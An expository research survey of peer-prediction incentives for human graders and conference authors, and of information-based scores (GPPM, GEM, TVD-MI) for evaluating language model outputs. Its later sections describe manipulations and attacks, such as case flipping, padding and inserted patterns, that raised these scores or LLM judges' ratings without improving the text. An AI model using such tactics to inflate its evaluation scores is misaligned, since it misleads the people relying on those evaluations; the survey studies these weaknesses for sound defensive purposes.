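- The other person's report depends on that signal only through the fact that the reader wants to know. The summarisers may make independent errors about whether the news is good, but they may not share irrelevant details such as the time of publication.
- The reader is ideal in the sense above.
- Quality means how well the reader can forecast the fact, as measured by a strictly proper scoring rule.

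If two impressions imply the same forecast of the fact, then under the second condition they also imply the same forecast of the other person's report, so merging them loses no shared information. An alteration that loses shared information must therefore merge impressions that imply different forecasts of the fact. The ideal reader then has to use one forecast for all the merged impressions, which gets a worse expected score under a strictly proper rule than using a separate forecast for each.

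If any of the last three conditions fails, a report can lose information without becoming worse. Removing the time of publication doesn't harm an investor. Replacing a dense technical summary with a plain verdict discards information, but may help a reader who couldn't follow the original. And an investor who buys after any favourable verdict is no worse off when "excellent" and "good" become one label, even though Shannon information falls.

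To deter gaming, every loss of quality must also lower the score. Shannon information has this property for an ideal reader if the fact has only two possible values and the other person's report is informative about it. In that case, any alteration that worsens the reader's forecast merges impressions that also imply different forecasts of the other report, which lowers the score. TVD-MI lacks this property, since merging "excellent" and "good" can worsen the forecast while the score stays at 0.30. Neither measure falls when verdicts are reversed, although reversal misleads a reader who takes them at face value.

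## Can peer grading make careless or dishonest grading costly?

In peer grading, students mark each other's work, and the teacher also marks them on how well they graded. This lets a large course set essays and proofs that its staff wouldn't have time to read. But careful reading takes effort, and students can skip it by giving everyone a high mark. Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown (2021) report in *Mechanical TA 2* that they saw this in their own classes.

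Payments for shared information need no trusted marks, but their guarantees assume that graders can coordinate only through their impressions of the work's quality. Two graders could also coordinate on the many other features of an essay that both can notice.

### Agreeing without reading

Suppose two students mark the same essays "good" or "bad". Half the essays are good, and careful readers agree 80% of the time, like the summarisers in the earlier example. Half the essays are also long, and length has nothing to do with quality. The teacher uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which is how often the students' marks agree on the same essay minus how often they agree on different essays.

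| What both students report | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on different essays | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful verdict | 80% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Length ("good" if long) | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Careful verdict and length | 80% | 25% | 0.55 |
| Always "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Students who always write "good" still earn nothing, but marking by length earns more than careful reading. If the form had room for both, reading would add only 0.05 to what length earns alone, so a student would skip it whenever the effort outweighed that gain. Marking by length is also an equilibrium. A student who reads carefully while the other marks by length earns nothing, because the two sets of marks are unrelated.

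An essay's length is a *cheap signal*, a feature that all graders can easily observe but that is a poor guide to quality. The data processing inequality does not protect against grading by length, because length is not an altered version of a student's verdict on the essay.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) models this situation with two signals for each piece of work. The high-quality signal is informative but takes effort to obtain. The low-quality signal takes no effort, and in the simplest version of the model it is the same for all students and unrelated to the work's quality. The teacher wants students to obtain the high-quality signal and report it honestly.

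Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on students' reports can guarantee that honest effort is the equilibrium with the highest reward, unless the designer knows beforehand how the signals are distributed. Suppose honest reporting is an equilibrium for two kinds of signal, A and B, and the reward for A is at least as high as for B. In one class, careful verdicts are distributed like A and length like B. In another class the two are swapped, so students who report length are rewarded at least as well as those who read the work. The scheme can't correct for this because its only input is the reports, and reports distributed like A look the same whether they come from careful reading or from length.

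Even if A and B give the same reward, every student in the second class is better off not reading, because reading takes effort and looking at the length doesn't. So for any such scheme, there is some class in which all the students would prefer the equilibrium without effort.

The theorem does not mean that every class is like this. If students' judgements of which essays were long matched only 75% of the time, marking by length would earn 0.25. Careful reading would then be the better choice as long as the effort was worth less than 0.05. But students can look for another low-effort signal that they agree on more often. Gao and colleagues point out that students can generate a shared coin flip from just a description of the work, for example by a fixed calculation on its text. A simple version would be to write "good" whenever the title has an even number of letters.

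### How many essays must a teacher check?

A teacher can tie the payments to quality by having a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, mark a random sample of the essays. Gao and colleagues consider a simple scheme in which a student's pay for grading an essay depends on how well the student's mark matches the assistant's, or is a fixed amount W if the assistant didn't mark that essay. Other students' marks don't affect the student's pay, so careful and honest grading can be a dominant strategy.

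Let p be the probability that the assistant checks an essay, and let c be the cost of reading it carefully, in the same units as the payments. Students don't know in advance which essays the assistant will check. Suppose the assistant's verdict agrees with a careful student's 80% of the time, and the payment for a checked essay is again agreement on that essay minus agreement on different essays. The expected payoffs per essay are

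- careful reading: 0.30p + (1 − p)W − c
- marking by length: 0 × p + (1 − p)W

W is the same in both lines, so reading is worthwhile if p is at least c/0.30. If the effort of reading, c, is 0.10, the assistant must check at least a third of the essays. A student who reads carefully and then reverses the verdict expects to lose 0.30 on each checked essay, so lying after doing the work is even worse for the student than not reading.

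A hybrid scheme would replace the fixed payment for unchecked essays with Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which compares students' marks. If everyone reads carefully, each student gets 0.30 per essay whether or not the assistant checks it, for a net payoff of 0.30 − c. If everyone marks by length, each student gets 0.50 for each unchecked essay and nothing for each checked one, or 0.50(1 − p) on average. Careful reading gives at least as high a net payoff only if p is at least 0.4 + 2c.

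| Cost of reading an essay | Checks needed with fixed pay | Checks needed with the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10% | 46% |
| 0.10 | 33% | 60% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 100% |

The hybrid needs more checks because the checks must also outweigh the reward for agreeing on length. Gao and colleagues consider the case where reading takes no effort and nobody checks. They prove that if marking by an easily observed signal, such as length, is then an equilibrium that pays at least as well as honesty, a hybrid never needs fewer checks than fixed pay. They found that this condition held for every suitable peer-prediction scheme they knew of, assuming that students all see the same coin flip without error.

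The comparison depends on what the teacher wants. When reading costs less than 0.30, honest effort is an equilibrium under the hybrid without any checks, and checks are needed only to make it the best-paid equilibrium. The theorem's condition can also fail. If students' judgements of length match only 75% of the time and reading costs 0.10, the hybrid needs to check only 20% of the essays to make reading pay as well as judging by length, compared with 33% under fixed pay. Even then, fixed pay has the stronger guarantee, because careful reading is best whatever the other students do.

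Three other quantities affect the number of checks:

- **The assistant's accuracy.** A careful student in this example is right about 89% of the time. If the assistant were always right, careful reading would earn 0.39 on a checked essay instead of 0.30, and a reading cost of 0.10 would require checks on 26% of the essays.
- **How well the cheap signal predicts quality.** If length matched the assistant's verdict 65% of the time, marking by length would earn 0.15 on a checked essay. The advantage of reading would be halved, and the assistant would have to check 67% of the essays. If length predicted the verdict perfectly, no number of checks would make reading worthwhile, but the teacher would have no reason to want it.
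- **The size of the reward.** If the payment for a checked essay were ten times as large, the assistant could check a tenth as many. A teacher can usually set aside only a small part of the course mark for grading, however, which limits how far this can go.

### Checking some marks more often than others

A teacher can save more work by making the chance of a check depend on the mark a student gives. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, find the best way to do this when there are only two possible marks. In their scheme, a student earns a reward only if the assistant checks the mark they gave and agrees with it.

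In one of their examples, 80% of the essays are good, students and assistants are each right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading an essay. A careful student's mark matches the assistant's 82% of the time, while that of a student who always writes "good" matches 74% of the time. If the assistant checked every essay, the extra 8 percentage points would be worth 0.08 × 25 = 2 units of effort, and reading takes 1 unit. If the checking rate is the same for all marks, the assistant must check half of them to make up for the effort of reading.

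The best scheme checks about 10% of "good" marks and 29% of "bad" marks. Students can earn a reward only when they are checked, so someone who always writes "good" has few chances to earn one. Someone who always writes "bad" is checked more often but seldom matches the assistant. Both strategies earn a net payoff of about 1.88 units per essay, the same as careful reading after subtracting the effort. If the rates were any lower, at least one of these strategies would earn more than careful reading.

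With three students marking each essay, the assistant has to read 18% of the essays instead of 50%. With ten students the figure is 23%, because at least one student's mark is more likely to trigger a check. Part of the reduction from 50% comes from ignoring some of the assistant's marks. When the assistant reads an essay because one student wrote "bad", the scheme only sometimes compares the assistant's mark with the "good" marks from other students. Comparing them every time would more often reward students who mark every essay "good", and Zarkoob and colleagues prove that the assistant would then have to read more essays overall. When "good" and "bad" are equally common, as in the 80% example, ignoring some of the assistant's marks doesn't reduce the reading.

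In the 2021 system, Mechanical TA 2, an assistant doing a spot check marks the essay and also rates each student's written review out of ten, so a lucky guess at the mark is not enough. New students start in a supervised group, where an assistant re-marks everything and only the assistant's mark counts. By default, they leave the group once they have earned at least 35 of the 50 points available on their five most recent reviews. The system can also reward students for matching the consensus of other students, but its designers turned this option off by default because of Gao and colleagues' result.

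A study of an earlier version of the peer-grading system found that it greatly reduced teaching assistants' work in a large class. The system combined spot checks with practice essays and supervised groups. It helped students grade more accurately, but how much the spot checks contributed is unclear.

### How large must a colluding group be?

The argument about low-effort signals covers the case where everyone coordinates, which may be difficult in a large class. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, calculate how many people must collude before they can gain. They study Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's scheme, which scores each report as a forecast of the other reports. The colluders agree on a plan beforehand but can't share their impressions afterwards.

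In their example, 100 people each report "high" or "low". On average, two-thirds of them get a high impression. Someone with a high impression thinks any other person has an 80% chance of having one too, while someone with a low impression puts that chance at 40%. Each person is paid their average score against the other 99, using a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. If everyone is honest, each person's expected pay is 0.627.

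Members of a group that always reports "high" get 0.92 from each comparison with another member, but average only 0.52 from each comparison with an honest person. Members of a group of 27 can expect slightly less than the break-even score of 0.627, and members of a group of 28 slightly more. Switching to the log score raises the smallest profitable group size only from 28 to 29.

Colluders might also insist on a plan that benefits them whatever impression they form. Someone with a low impression has more to lose by reporting "high", because honest people are then less likely to report "high" too. A group that insists on this needs at least 45 members.

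Collusion is more attractive when honest grading takes effort, which Han and colleagues' model does not include. Suppose 100 students grade under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, and a group of k agrees to mark by length. A member earns 0.50 from each comparison with another member and nothing from comparisons with other students, for an average of 0.50 × (k − 1)/99. If reading takes no effort, this exceeds the honest payoff of 0.30 once the group has 61 members. If reading costs 0.10 in effort, the honest payoff falls to 0.20, and 41 members are enough.

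### What people do in laboratories and classrooms

Alice Gao's experiment on Mechanical Turk also found that participants could coordinate on uninformative reports. Gao and colleagues' 2016 paper cites three other studies in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction. Collusion is therefore a real possibility but not a certainty.

In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) describe a more encouraging classroom experiment by Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca at the Swiss university EPFL. Students on an artificial intelligence course graded quizzes for extra credit. Some earned credit under a version of the Peer Truth Serum, which rewards graders for agreeing with each other and gives larger rewards for agreement on rarer marks. These students graded more accurately than those who earned credit under simpler rules. The experiment did not establish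 whether they worked harder or had only stopped misreporting what they saw.

The Peer Truth Serum still rewards students for grading by an easy signal such as length. Suppose it pays one divided by the frequency of the mark that two students agree on. In the 80% example, careful students match 80% of the time and get 2 for each match, so they average 1.6, while students who always write "good" average 1. But students who mark by length always match and earn 2. The EPFL students graded more accurately than the comparison groups, so they evidently had not settled on such a signal for those quizzes. They might have found one over a longer course.

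### Fair pay and honest incentives can conflict

A scheme can reward honesty on average and still give individual students unfair marks. Burrell and Schoenebeck point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They use the term *measurement integrity* for a scheme's ability to reward people according to the quality of their reports.

Suppose two students each mark 40 essays in the 80% example. One reads them all carefully, and the other reads half and guesses the rest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, the careful student earns an average of 0.30 per essay and the careless student earns 0.15. But if the teacher compares each mark with that of a single randomly chosen classmate, the careless student will still earn more than the careful one about 14% of the time.

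Burrell and Schoenebeck tested several schemes on simulated courses and on real peer marks from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, which numbered more than 10,000 after processing. The simulated students differed in effort and in how generously they marked. To test fairness, they compared students' rewards with the accuracy of their marks. To test resistance to strategy, they changed one student's marks at a time and recorded whether that student's reward moved up or down in the class ranking.

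The fairest schemes were often the simplest. One simple scheme paid students by how close their marks were to the average mark for each piece of work. When simulated students reported honestly, their pay became an almost perfect measure of their accuracy as the number of assignments grew. On the real data, this scheme and a version that corrected for how generously each student marked gave the best rankings on average.

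The same schemes were easy to game. Students could do well by moving every mark halfway towards the usual class average. If the average is 7 out of 10 and a student thinks a piece of work deserves 3, they report 5. This often raises the student's reward because an unusually low impression is partly due to error, so the other students' marks will probably be higher. But the reported marks make weak work look better than the student believes it is. When nearly everyone else gave full marks, doing the same also earned a high reward.

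Most information-based schemes resisted manipulation better but ranked students' accuracy poorly, partly because each student marks only a few pieces of work and the schemes need a lot of data to estimate how reports are related. Burrell and Schoenebeck got better results by adding a statistical model of each student's generosity and reliability. With this model, a scheme based on Shannon information became one of the fairest information-based schemes. In the simulations, switching to any of the tested strategies under this scheme essentially never increased a student's reward on average.

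These tests covered six simple strategies, none of which based marks on an easily observed feature such as length. The good results for the Shannon scheme therefore show that it resists habits such as hedging or giving everyone high marks, but not that it resists students who agree to mark by length. The "true" marks in the real data were also imperfect, because some came from an algorithm that combined instructors' marks with students'.

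### Keeping graders from affecting their own rank

Students sometimes have a reason to grade dishonestly even if reading takes no effort. If only the best essays in a class receive an A, a student can improve their chances by marking down strong rivals. Spot checks deter this only if the expected penalty is larger than the benefit of a better rank.

*Impartial selection* instead removes the benefit of dishonest marking, by choosing winners so that nobody's marks can affect their own chance of winning. A simple method is to divide the class at random into two groups and have each group mark the other's essays. If the teacher gives an A to the top essay in each group, a student's marks can change who wins only in the other group.

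The drawback is that the best essays don't always get an A. In a class of 20 with two groups of ten, the two best essays end up in the same group 9 times out of 19. Only one of them can then get an A, even if every student marks perfectly.

Impartial selection also gives students no reason to read carefully. A student who marks at random has the same chance of an A as one who spends an hour on each essay, so the teacher still needs spot checks to reward effort. And if two friends are in opposite groups, each can favour the other's essay.

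### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Large machine learning conferences also depend on peer review, and their review scores are noisy. Many authors submit several papers at once and know something about which are better, but they would have a reason to exaggerate if asked to score their own work. *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism* (Su, 2022) shows how to use what authors know by asking them only to rank their papers against each other, before they see any reviews.

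In Su's *Isotonic Mechanism*, the organisers adjust the review scores to agree with the author's ranking, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. Suppose four papers receive scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third paper above the second. The adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. The second and third papers each get the average of 7 and 4, because that is the smallest change that stops the second from scoring higher than the third.

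Su proves that an honest ranking gives the author the highest expected benefit under three assumptions. The author must know the true order of the papers. The errors in the review scores must follow the same pattern for every paper. The author's total benefit must be the sum of the benefits from each paper. Each of these benefits must be a convex function of the paper's score that never decreases, so that each extra point is worth at least as much as the last. Su argues that this last assumption is reasonable at conferences because an award does much more for a paper than a small step up from an ordinary acceptance.

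Convexity matters because the adjustment never changes the total of an author's scores. A false ranking tends to pull the scores closer together, which takes points from the best papers and gives them to weaker ones. Suppose reviewers correctly give an author's two papers 8 and 4. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, and the reverse ranking changes both to 6.

| How the author benefits | Honest ranking (8 and 4) | Reversed ranking (6 and 6) |
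|---|---|---|
| Score squared (convex) | 80 | 72 |
| The score itself | 12 | 12 |
| Square root of the score | 4.83 | 4.90 |
| One point per paper scoring at least 6 | 1 | 2 |

With squared scores, lying makes the review scores less accurate and reduces the author's benefit by 8 points. An author who cares only about the total score neither gains nor loses by lying. If a conference accepts every paper above a fixed threshold, the author benefits from lying because the strong paper can raise the weak one's score above the threshold.

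Su also proves that, under the same assumptions, only questions based on comparisons between an author's own papers can guarantee honest answers. The method therefore can't get any useful information from an author who submits only one paper.

### The trials at ICML

Su, Zhang and colleagues (*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, 2024) tested the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), using 1,342 authors' rankings of 2,592 papers. Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so the researchers picked one of each paper's review scores at random and tested how well it predicted the average of the others. The average squared error was 2.57. Adjusting the scores to fit the authors' rankings reduced it by 19% to 23%, depending on how the researchers combined rankings from a paper's co-authors.

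The rankings also predicted the papers' later influence. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, report that the papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations on average as those they ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' top choices.

These results show that authors know something useful about their papers, but not whether they would report it honestly if lying could help them. The conference had promised not to use the rankings in its decisions, so authors had nothing to gain by lying. Only 59.4% of those surveyed thought they would be likely to give the same ranking if it could affect decisions.

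The ICML 2026 organisers planned to use the rankings cautiously. They would compare each paper's original score with its adjusted score and flag large differences to the area chairs, who oversee the reviews. An area chair could then re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer, but would not know whether the author's ranking had raised or lowered the score. Taking part was optional.

This policy limits the damage a false ranking can do, but it departs from the conditions of Su's theorem, which assumes that authors benefit directly from higher adjusted scores. A flag only brings a paper more attention. The organisers also chose to average the adjusted scores from all of a paper's authors, because averaging had reduced the error most in 2023. According to the 2023 study, averaging does not generally guarantee honest rankings, though the two less accurate methods do under certain conditions.

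In *Rejoinder* (May 2026), Su, Zhang and colleagues responded to several groups of researchers who had commented on the 2023 experiment. Some commenters raised the threshold problem, in which authors who want as many acceptances as possible may rank a borderline paper above one that is sure to get in. Others pointed out that a professor might favour a student who is about to look for a job, or that authors might favour papers on which they are listed first. In each case, the author values something other than a convex function of each paper's score, so the proof no longer applies.

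Su and colleagues accept these concerns as valid. They argue for starting with low-stakes uses, and say that only experiments in which rankings have consequences can show how authors will behave. They described ICML 2026 as the first such deployment and expected to report its results later in the year. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the method to choose award winners. It may be more promising for this purpose, because the large jump in value at the top fits the convexity assumption better than a fixed acceptance threshold does.

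Another objection was that the method helps prolific authors most, since a longer ranking gives the organisers more information. Su and colleagues found that splitting long lists of papers into smaller groups by topic made the improvement more even, while still reducing the average squared error by about 21%. A first trial may also miss some kinds of gaming, because the conference takes place every year and authors can learn how their rankings affect the outcome and adjust them.

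## Does scoring shared information work on language model outputs?

A score for shared information depends on how often each pair of reports occurs. An evaluator can count how often two graders both write "good", but two written reviews of the same paper almost never match word for word, and free text allows far too many pairs to count. Researchers therefore use language models to estimate how much information two texts share. The data processing inequality limits only the true amount, so it protects the score from gaming only if the estimate is good.

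### Predicting one review from another

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) extended peer prediction from multiple-choice answers and numbers to written reports. Its Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) rewards a reviewer according to how well a language model can predict a colleague's review after reading the reviewer's own. The model assigns a probability to each successive word of the colleague's review, and the reward is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. This is Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's scheme with a language model supplying the forecast, so the evaluator no longer needs to know the probabilities beforehand. If the model forecasts accurately, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium.

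*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) turns this payment into GEM, a metric for comparing language models. GEM subtracts the log probability that the model gave the colleague's review before being shown the reviewer's. If the log probability rises from −210 to −195, the score is 15. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the reviewer wrote, so it leaves the incentives unchanged, but it makes the average score an estimate of Shannon information.

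Two reviews written in the same style are easier to predict from each other even if their content differs, so another model first rewrites both in a standard style. A variant called GEM-S also shows the predicting model the paper's abstract, so a reviewer gains little by repeating it.

Suppose one reviewer's reports are a garbled version of another's. GEM guarantees that, with unlimited data, the garbled reports outscore the originals by at most ε if the model's predictions from the originals are within ε of the truth in KL divergence. The model's predictions from the garbled reports don't have to be accurate. The log score is proper, so inaccurate predictions can only lower the average score.

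In the 2024 tests, padding reviews with empty sentences or having a model reword them did not significantly raise GEM, but both raised the scores GPT-4o gave when it judged reviews directly. GEM did less well in larger tests that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, where seven of 30 manipulations significantly raised it. Five of the seven were on reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. One of those five, a rewording that could also reorganise the review, raised the score by only 0.07 standard deviations. The score may have risen because a better-organised review is easier for the model to match with another.

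### Asking whether two texts share a source

GPPM and GEM need the model's word-by-word probabilities, which some commercial providers don't release. Robertson and Koyejo's TVD-MI needs only a language model's verdict on whether two responses share a source. With that model as the *critic*, the score is

true positive rate + true negative rate − 1,

where the true positive rate is the share of matched pairs that the critic accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects. A critic that accepts 85% of matched pairs and rejects 90% of mismatched ones gives a score of 0.75. One that accepts everything gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

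The formula comes from the definition of total variation distance, which is the largest difference any test can achieve between its acceptance rates on two distributions. Here the distributions are matched and mismatched pairs. For the two summarisers whose verdicts agree on 80% of articles, the best test accepts a pair when the verdicts are the same. It accepts 80% of matched pairs and 50% of mismatched ones, so the TVD-MI is 0.30, as in the earlier calculation.

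A critic that falls short of the best test gives a score below the true TVD-MI. The score is therefore a lower bound on the information that two texts share, but it can still be gamed. Suppose two summaries have a true TVD-MI of 0.80 and the critic gives them a score of 0.60. Rewriting one of them might make the shared details easier to detect, raising the score to 0.70 even though the true value falls to 0.78.

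### How much can a sample certify?

Robertson and Koyejo prefer total variation to Shannon information partly because of a theorem about small samples, which extends a 2020 result by David McAllester and Karl Stratos. Suppose an evaluator has N pairs of reports and wants to certify a minimum amount of shared information, using a method that works for any distribution. Let δ be the allowed probability of error, let k be any positive whole number, and let K = 2kN². With probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, the evaluator can certify no more than

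- 1 − 1/K for TVD-MI
- log K for Shannon information.

The proof compares the real distribution with a stand-in that keeps the kN² most likely pairs of reports and replaces the rest with kN² equally likely substitutes. A sample of N pairs seldom contains the same rare pair twice, just as two people in a small group seldom share a birthday. If no rare pair repeats, the two distributions produce the same pattern of counts, and the evaluator can't tell them apart. Any safe claim about the real distribution must therefore also be true of the stand-in, which has only K possible pairs, so its shared information can't exceed the limits above.

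With 100 pairs and k = 10, K is 200,000, so the limit is 0.999995 for TVD-MI and 12.2 nats (natural-log units) for Shannon information. If both reports quote the same random 40-digit number, they share 92 nats. Certifying that much would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ pairs.

This is a drawback of Shannon information for anyone who needs a certificate, but it matters little for accuracy in practice. TVD-MI can never exceed 1, so a limit of 0.999995 hardly restricts it, and the theorem doesn't show that any method gets close to that limit. The theorem also applies only to methods that count recurring pairs without using their content, whereas a critic uses the content of the text. An estimate of Shannon information can be accurate even if nobody can certify it from the sample alone.

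The random error in a TVD-MI score is simpler to calculate. With 400 matched and 400 mismatched pairs, drawn independently, the error is below about 0.07 in 95% of cases. Using more pairs reduces this uncertainty about how well one particular critic performs, but it doesn't help measure how far that critic falls short of the best test.

### A test on ten kinds of text

Robertson and Koyejo tested the scores on two collections of translations, seven of summaries and one of peer reviews from ICLR 2023. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses except some human-written references, following about 30 different sets of instructions, or strategies, for each kind of text. Under good-faith strategies, it did the task faithfully or changed only the style, for example by summarising the news in poetic language. Under problematic strategies, it distorted the content or saved effort, for example by altering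 facts or skimming the paper under review. GPT-4o-mini also served as the critic and as an LLM judge, which chose the better of two responses with or without seeing the source.

The researchers measured the gap between good-faith and problematic strategies as an *effect size*, the difference between the average scores divided by their typical spread. They decided beforehand that a score needed an effect size above 0.5 to pass. The table gives six of the ten results, with the number of source words per output word in the second column.

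| Text | Compression | TVD-MI | GPPM | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary translation (Opus Books) | 1.3 | 1.97 | 2.19 | 2.62 | 0.28 |
| Medical summaries (PubMed) | 6.7 | 6.53 | 3.19 | 8.14 | 3.25 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 13.8 | 5.87 | 3.42 | 3.55 | 0.73 |
| Reddit stories | 16.1 | 7.24 | 3.76 | 2.70 | 0.05 |
| Very short summaries (XSum) | 18.5 | 6.69 | 2.85 | 3.39 | −0.28 |
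| Peer reviews (ICLR) | 20.2 | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.26 | −1.69 |

TVD-MI, GPPM and an estimate of Shannon information passed in all ten domains. The judge without the source passed in only four, and it rated problematic work above good-faith work on XSum and ICLR. With the source, the judge failed only on peer reviews, and it separated the groups more clearly than TVD-MI did on medical summaries.

TVD-MI succeeded partly because of how Robertson and Koyejo defined the groups. They counted a strategy as good faith if it was supposed to preserve information, so the test shows that TVD-MI can detect lost information, which is not always the same as lost quality. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, they counted translating a sentence into poetry as good faith, but translating it into words a child could understand as low effort.

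The large effect sizes also make individual scores look more reliable than they are. The researchers calculated the AUC for single items, which is how often two faithful responses scored higher together than a faithful response paired with a problematic one. In the first version of the paper, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.77 for TVD-MI, 0.64 to 0.72 for the scores based on word probabilities, and 0.50 to 0.63 for the judges, where 0.50 is chance. TVD-MI therefore got about a quarter of these comparisons wrong. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.77 would mean an effect size of only about 1. The much larger effect sizes in the table presumably come from averaging over many items, so TVD-MI is better suited to comparing systems than to judging a single response.

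The researchers found that detection worked best at around ten source words per output word, although they had expected it to get steadily harder with more compression. The seven summary collections alone don't show this peak, since TVD-MI had its highest effect size among them at a compression of 16.1. The peak depends on the weaker results for translation and peer review, which differ from summarisation in many ways besides compression.

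### Same paper, different opinion

The first version of the paper claimed reliable scores for single items even at the high compression of peer reviews. The later version acknowledges that every method performed close to chance on peer review. Some kinds of bad reviewing lowered average TVD-MI scores only slightly.

| ICLR reviews | TVD-MI | Judge with paper | Judge without paper |
|---|---|---|---|
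| Faithful | 0.901 | 0.698 | 0.909 |
| Low effort | 0.894 | 0.539 | 0.777 |
| Altered results | 0.893 | 0.565 | 0.750 |
| Misdescribed method | 0.758 | 0.615 | 0.913 |
| Written by the conference's reviewers | 0.818 | 0.436 | 0.383 |

A low-effort review lost only 0.007 points, and one that altered the paper's results lost 0.008. Reviews that misdescribed the method lost much more under TVD-MI, but the judge that wasn't given the paper scored them slightly above the faithful ones.

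A simple model suggests why a lazy review can score so well. Suppose reviewers cover 100 equally likely papers, and each review contains only its paper's title. The critic recognises every matched pair and mistakes a mismatched pair for a match only when both reviews are about the same paper, which happens 1% of the time, so TVD-MI is 0.99. Now suppose the reviewers read the papers and add verdicts, which agree 80% of the time for the same paper. TVD-MI stays at exactly 0.99, because even opposite verdicts on the same paper are 40 times as common among matched pairs as among mismatched ones, so the best critic accepts them too. Shannon information rises from 4.61 to 4.80, so it rewards reading at least somewhat.

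*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in measuring how far apart the outputs of two language models are. Total variation has the advantage that researchers can estimate it from finite samples, but it can quickly approach its maximum when the outputs differ greatly. KL divergence, on which Shannon information is based, has no maximum.

The 2026 tests by Xu and colleagues fit this explanation. On ICLR reviews, replacing a review with a review of a different paper lowered TVD-MI by almost nine standard deviations. Reversing the review's verdict, for example from accept to reject, lowered it by 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Reversing the verdict also had no significant effect in one of two collections of student peer reviews.

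### Scoring with a third of the measurements

Comparing every pair of systems on every item is expensive, since 30 systems make 435 pairs per item. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, reduced the cost with a model from educational testing called item response theory, which separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of each question. It assumes that

score of system i on item j ≈ θᵢ − bⱼ,

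where θᵢ is the system's ability and bⱼ is the item's difficulty. Once an evaluator has estimated these from some of the scores, the model can fill in the rest.

When Robertson fitted the model to 33% of the scores for the PubMed summaries, its typical error on scores not used in the fit was 0.117, compared with 0.111 when it was fitted to 80%. The ranking of the 30 systems barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would mean identical rankings). Using Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the critic instead of GPT-4o-mini gave a similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.87.

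These correlations show that the sparse ranking agrees with the full TVD-MI ranking, so if the full ranking is wrong, sparse scoring reproduces its mistakes. On ICLR reviews, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95, but the AUC for separating faithful from problematic strategies was only 0.646, compared with 0.967 on PubMed.

Robertson also argues against the logistic transformation that item response models normally use. Under the formula above, the gap between two systems' scores should be the same on every item. The median departure from this was 0.08 to 0.15 for the raw scores and 0.44 to 0.59 after the transformation, but the transformation stretches the scale, which by itself makes departures look larger. The two versions predicted unseen PubMed scores almost equally well, with errors of 0.121 and 0.123.

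The paper doesn't test gaming. It also describes the critic as deciding whether two responses came from the same system, but it reuses data from the earlier study, where the critic judged whether the responses shared a source.

### Four attacks that raised the score

Robertson and Koyejo tested deliberate attacks on one collection, the summaries of Reddit stories. They flipped the case of letters, imposed a uniform format, added constant padding, or inserted patterns derived from the context. The next table shows how each attack changed the scores and the effect size, which measures how well TVD-MI separates good-faith from problematic work.

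| Attack | TVD-MI score | TVD-MI effect size | Score from judge with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case flipping | +7.0% | −31% | −11% |
| Uniform format | +7.7% | −18% | 0% |
| Constant padding | +2.9% | −6% | −6.4% |
| Inserted patterns | +11% | −26% | −34% |

TVD-MI still distinguished faithful from problematic work with an AUC above 0.70, while the judges' AUCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.54. But all four attacks raised the TVD-MI score, so anyone paid according to that score would have gained from using them, even though none makes a summary more useful. None of the attacks raised the scores given by the judge with the source, although that judge was worse at distinguishing good work from bad.

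These increases don't contradict the data processing inequality, which doesn't account for the critic's errors. The inserted patterns may also have added information from the source. But participants are paid according to the critic's estimate, so a proof about the true value would not have deterred them.

The results only partly support the first version's claim that bounded measures resist attack better than unbounded ones. TVD-MI lost less of its effect size than the Shannon estimate, 21% on average against 82%. But GPPM lost only 5%, although log probabilities have no lower limit. The first version hides this counterexample by grouping GPPM with the bounded measures. It also reports a change of −2,157% for the judge without the source under case flipping. That judge's effect size started at only 0.05, so a fall to about −1 produces a percentage this large.

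### Checking one claim at a time

Xu and colleagues tested TVD-MI more widely in 2026, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the critic. None of their 30 manipulations significantly raised the score. When the same model rated texts directly, 20 of the 30 succeeded. Since the model was the same in both cases, the protection came from the scoring method.

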